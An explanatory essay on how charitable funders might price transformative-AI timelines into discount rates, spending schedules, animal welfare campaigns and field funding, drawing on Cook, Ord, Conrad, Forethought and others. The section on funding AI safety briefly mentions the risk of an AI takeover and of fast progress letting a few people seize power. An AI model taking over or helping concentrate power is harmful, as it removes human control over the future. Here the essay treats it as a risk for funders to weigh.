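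Many charitable programs produce benefits over many years. Deworming children, for example, is valuable largely because it may raise their earnings as adults. In 2022 GiveWell discounted such benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some major change would disrupt them. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) argues that the 1.4 points were too low. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was then 2040, 18 years away, which implies a chance of about 3.8% each year, since (1 − 0.038)^18 ≈ 0.5. Using that figure, plus a little for other upheavals, raises the total discount rate from 4% to 7% and cuts the estimated value of deworming charities by 45% to 46%. With the AI Impacts median of 2059, the rate would be about 5% and the estimated value would fall by 19%.

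The effect can be larger for animal welfare. In a cost-effectiveness estimate of the charity Anima International's work in Poland, companies' promises to treat animals better stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, show that the figure drops to 9 years if the promises have a 10% chance of becoming irrelevant each year. They call this model oversimplified, but feel fairly strongly that funders should apply some such discount. They also suggest a cruder rule of ignoring any benefit more than ten years away. The yearly discount is better because it reduces value gradually, counting a benefit at 39% of its value in year 9 and 31% in year 11, while the cruder rule counts the first in full and ignores the second.

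### A model of quick and slow spending

A funder also has to decide how much to spend each year. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, built a model of this for funders of global health and animal welfare. Quick projects, such as providing pain relief, help only in the year the funder pays for them. Slow projects, such as improving a child's education, add to a stock of benefits that gradually fades. Unspent money earns interest, and each extra dollar spent in the same year does less good than the one before. The model looks for the spending schedule that maximises the total, over all years, of

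(benefit of this year's quick spending + benefit still flowing from slow spending) × P(no AGI yet)

It also includes a 50% chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends everything left on quick projects.

Cook ran the model with two timelines. One gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061, and the other gave 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. In both runs, capital grew by 5% a year, and a further 3% discount covered other risks. The best quick project did five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. The funder spent on both kinds of project in each run, with more going to quick ones when AGI was likely to come sooner.

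In a simplified calculation with the same inputs, a dollar spent on the quick project does 5 units of good. A dollar spent on the slow one does 1 unit in the first year and 20 in total, which means its benefits fade by about 5% a year. With the 3% discount and no AGI, the slow project is worth 2.5 times as much as the quick one. This ratio falls to about 1.7 with the later timeline and 1.2 with the earlier one. The quick project is worth more only if the yearly chance of AGI is above 12%, which puts the median less than six years away. Kokotajlo's dates are that early, but the AI Impacts survey's median for HLMI is 2042, which is too late.

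Cook warns that the model's results are sensitive to its inputs and shouldn't guide real decisions. The model assumes that opportunities to do good never change. It is also doubtful that funders will get a year's warning of TAI. Cook suggests preparing to spend quickly in case they do, but Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks uncertainty about when TAI will arrive is unlikely to go away until it is upon us. A funder who saves money for the final year may therefore never get to spend it.

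### Pricing in short timelines

Most funders outside AI have done little to adjust their spending to AI forecasts. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, writes that global health philanthropy has historically assumed the future will be relatively similar to the past. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI, and invites research on how global health grants should change in response. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on the request, which is 1% to 3% of what it committed to GiveWell's programmes for the year.

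Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thinks there is at least a 50% chance that AGI or TAI will arrive within one to six years. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) argues that other grantmakers are preparing for the money AI might bring them but not for what AI might do to their fields. *The AI Windfall* (Bollard, 2026) reports that people made rich by AI have already given tens of millions of dollars this year to help farmed animals.

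Conrad mainly advises grantmakers to ask what would hold a field back if science suddenly became much faster, and to spend more on that. For cultivated meat, this would mean more money for policy work. Conrad also advises them to look for new projects that would do 10 or 100 times as much good as their usual grants if transformative AI came soon. The other recommendations are to learn enough about AI to recognise a turning point, and to use AI tools to research each grant more thoroughly.

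Conrad offers the 2024 American election as a precedent. Global health and climate funders knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, but most had not prepared for the loss of the US foreign aid agency and much of the country's main climate law. The comparison supports preparing for likely shocks, but an election has a known date and few possible winners. Funders would find it much harder to predict which grants would still be useful after transformative AI.

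### Which animal campaigns are fast enough

*What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (Hazo, 2025) estimates how soon various campaigns could help animals. The table combines that review with corrections and additions from readers.

| Campaign | Time until animals benefit |
|---|---|
| Giving shrimp producers stunning machines | 6 to 8 months after an agreement |
| Gas stunning in chicken slaughterhouses, or machines that sex eggs before they hatch | Almost at once after installation |
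| Persuading people to eat less beef | Up to 18 to 22 months, because farmers have already bred the cattle |
| Moving hens out of cages | Months or years, depending on building work |
| Switching to slower-growing chickens | One to two years, now that breeders have built up stock |
| New welfare laws | Usually years, often with a phase-in period |
| Replacing meat with cultivated meat | Probably too long |

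Equipment helps animals quickly, partly because a few hatcheries and slaughterhouses handle animals from many farms. A campaign aimed at a supermarket takes longer because the supermarket has to persuade its suppliers, who may have to persuade theirs. Most legal campaigns are also slow. The main exceptions are court orders that stop an ongoing cruelty and efforts to block a harmful new policy.

The comparison also depends on how much good each campaign does. One reader, who works on corporate campaigns, pointed out that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the method of slaughter does. Even on the early timeline, a campaign that takes four years keeps 57% of its value, compared with 92% for one that takes seven months. The slower campaign is therefore the better choice if, before these reductions, it does more than 1.6 times as much good.

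*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, so advocates who want quick results would have to change their approach. But Harris is less optimistic about switching to quick results than about any other response he suggests. He thinks the switch would make factory farming less likely to have ended by the time transformative AI arrives, and that whether it has ended by then matters far more than suffering in the next few years. It would matter that much only if the treatment of animals before transformative AI shapes their treatment afterwards.

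### Benefits that survive TAI

Lizka and West discount benefits after transformative AI to roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal welfare at Coefficient Giving, objected that McDonald's might keep its promise to use cage-free eggs even if it replaced all its staff with machines. He listed six kinds of future for 2050 and thought the three in which the promise still matters were not obviously less likely than the others.

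West replied that some companies had used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon such promises, and that a complete change in the world economy would give them a stronger excuse. If companies could run McDonald's without people, they would probably also find something more profitable than cages, though it might be even crueller. *The future will be weirder than that* (2026) goes further, arguing that factory farming could not plausibly continue after transformative AI.

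Two of Bollard's three favourable futures are ones in which AGI never arrives or matters only about as much as the internet did. Neither counts as TAI, so the discount already allows for them. Only the third, in which the world changes radically but McDonald's survives, is a reason to count benefits after TAI. If a fraction k of a benefit survives, the funder should multiply the benefit by

P(no TAI by year t) + k × P(TAI by year t)

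Even a modest chance that benefits survive makes a large difference to long projects. If k is 0.2 for both projects in the earlier comparison, the slow one needs to do only 2.3 times as much good on the early timeline, instead of 4.0.

Some charitable work may be worth more if transformative AI (TAI) arrives. Readers of the GiveWell critique pointed out that a child saved from malaria could then live a longer and better life. Extra income would probably be worth less, because TAI might make the same family richer anyway. But TAI could take years to improve life in the poorest countries, which would still need ordinary aid until then. A funder who expects TAI to go well therefore has a reason to prefer saving lives to raising incomes, and should not apply the same discount to both.

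TAI could also make slow political work more valuable. If it made cultivated meat cheap, having prevented a ban would matter more. So would having rules against harmful farming methods that AI would otherwise make profitable. But this work has to succeed while governments still respond to ordinary campaigning.

### Fields that are hard to reopen

If a funder stops paying for a small field of research, the field's specialists find other jobs and students choose other subjects. Continuing to fund the field has option value, because the funder can wait for more information before making a choice that is hard to reverse. Research on wild animal welfare is an example, because it depends on a few funders and may take decades to produce useful policies.

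Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep such a field open and $20 million to rebuild it after it closes (both figures are invented). Keeping it open until the end of 2031 costs $5 million, and saves $20 million if TAI hasn't arrived by then and the funder still wants the field. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of both is above 25%. On the early timeline, the chance that TAI hasn't arrived is 50%, so a funder who would certainly still want the field should keep it open.

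This argument justifies giving a field enough money to keep its key people, but not funding every slow project at its present level. The funder should also avoid counting the same benefit twice. If the estimate of the field's value already includes what it might discover in the 2030s, the only benefit to add is the money saved by not having to rebuild the field later.

### Funding AI safety instead

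A funder who expects TAI soon might do better to try to influence it. Commenting on Cook's model, Jackson Wagner thought that someone who became convinced AGI was imminent and then spent everything on quick relief would be almost a parody. A reader of Conrad's article made a similar point. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider switching to AI safety, but thought few would, partly because they know their own fields better and AI safety organizations could hire people with years of experience. He also admitted that preparing an existing field for TAI might be a form of denial.

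The objection is strongest for large funders, who can hire new staff. It is weaker for someone like the biologist who wrote *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), who had neither the technical skills nor the policy convictions to help with AI safety. ScienceMon reasoned that it is best to give to global health now, because if superintelligence goes badly, nobody will be around to help in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need much help. A commenter replied that AI might instead leave billions of people without work while making capital more valuable, in which case savings could do a great deal of good later. Cook guessed that money probably won't be useful after AGI.

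Funders who do move into AI safety face the same question of timing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that effort counts most in the earliest, because the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. The note replies that reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth

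reduction in risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

and that the second term also depends on the date. Very fast progress might let a few people seize power, while a long delay might give authoritarian governments more influence. Two of the researchers guessed the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them. One found the future worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and the other found it worth 54% more. An AI safety worker would therefore have to reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario for it to be the better target.

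Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may be able to make a difference in scenarios where transformative AI arrives soon. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations exist and new staff have trained. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035, and that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on even later ones. The researchers admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Their ranking also leaves out how likely each scenario is, so funders have to add that themselves. The argument about how fast organisations can absorb money is more convincing than the estimates of the value of the future.

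Advice on how fast to spend also varies widely. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* (2026), a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before 2030 and invest most of the rest, partly because AI shares could rise a great deal. His critics would give 30% to 50%. They argue that many future donors already own AI shares, so if the shares rise tenfold, those donors' money will too. Money given now also lets organisations learn and expand before the critical period. That argument is persuasive if there are organisations that can use the money well.

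### Planning for one date or for many

Being unsure when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive doesn't justify planning around whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. But under the same uncertainty, many slow projects keep much of their expected value. Ord thinks a book would keep 80% of its value, even though it would take about five years to have much effect. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for TAI.

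One reason to fund slow projects is that they can grow. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He recommends that governments and universities do more to hedge against early transformative AI by giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have hedged too much and neglected projects that need five years or more.

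The following example compares three ways of planning. Suppose there is a 25% chance that TAI arrives in 2030, a 35% chance that it arrives in 2036 and a 40% chance that it arrives after 2041. A funder can support projects that pay off at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2038. A project given the whole budget would do 100, 160 or 300 units of good respectively, provided TAI hadn't arrived first. Returns diminish, so a third of the budget does 58% as much good as the whole.

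| Policy | TAI in 2030 | TAI in 2036 | TAI after 2041 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the worst case: all on the 2028 project | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plan for the median date: all on the 2033 project | 0 | 160 | 160 | 120 |
| Spread: a third on each | 58 | 150 | 323 | 196 |

A funder who plans as if transformative AI will arrive in the median year, 2036, achieves nothing if it arrives in 2030 and misses the best project if it arrives late. Planning for the worst case always achieves something. This approach makes sense in cryptography, where Mosca's rule shows that starting late can expose secrets permanently, but a charity that follows it gives up every slow project.

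Expecting transformative AI too late may be a worse mistake for funders than expecting it too early. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates that an AI risk funder who is wrongly almost sure of a medium timeline would gain 40% by switching to a short one and adjusting spending to match, while a funder who made the opposite mistake would gain 20% by correcting it. This supports leaning somewhat towards early dates, at least for AI safety, where work that comes too late may be worthless.

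Spreading the money does best in the table mainly because returns diminish. If each dollar did as much good as the last, putting a third into each project would average 113, slightly less than the 120 from putting everything into either the 2033 or the 2038 project. How much to spread therefore depends on the size of the funder. As it expanded in 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the good it requires per dollar from its health and wellbeing grants, and will now pay $100 to save a year of healthy life instead of about $50. At that scale, returns clearly diminish. Someone giving $1,000 a year hardly affects the returns and can put it all into the project with the highest discounted value.
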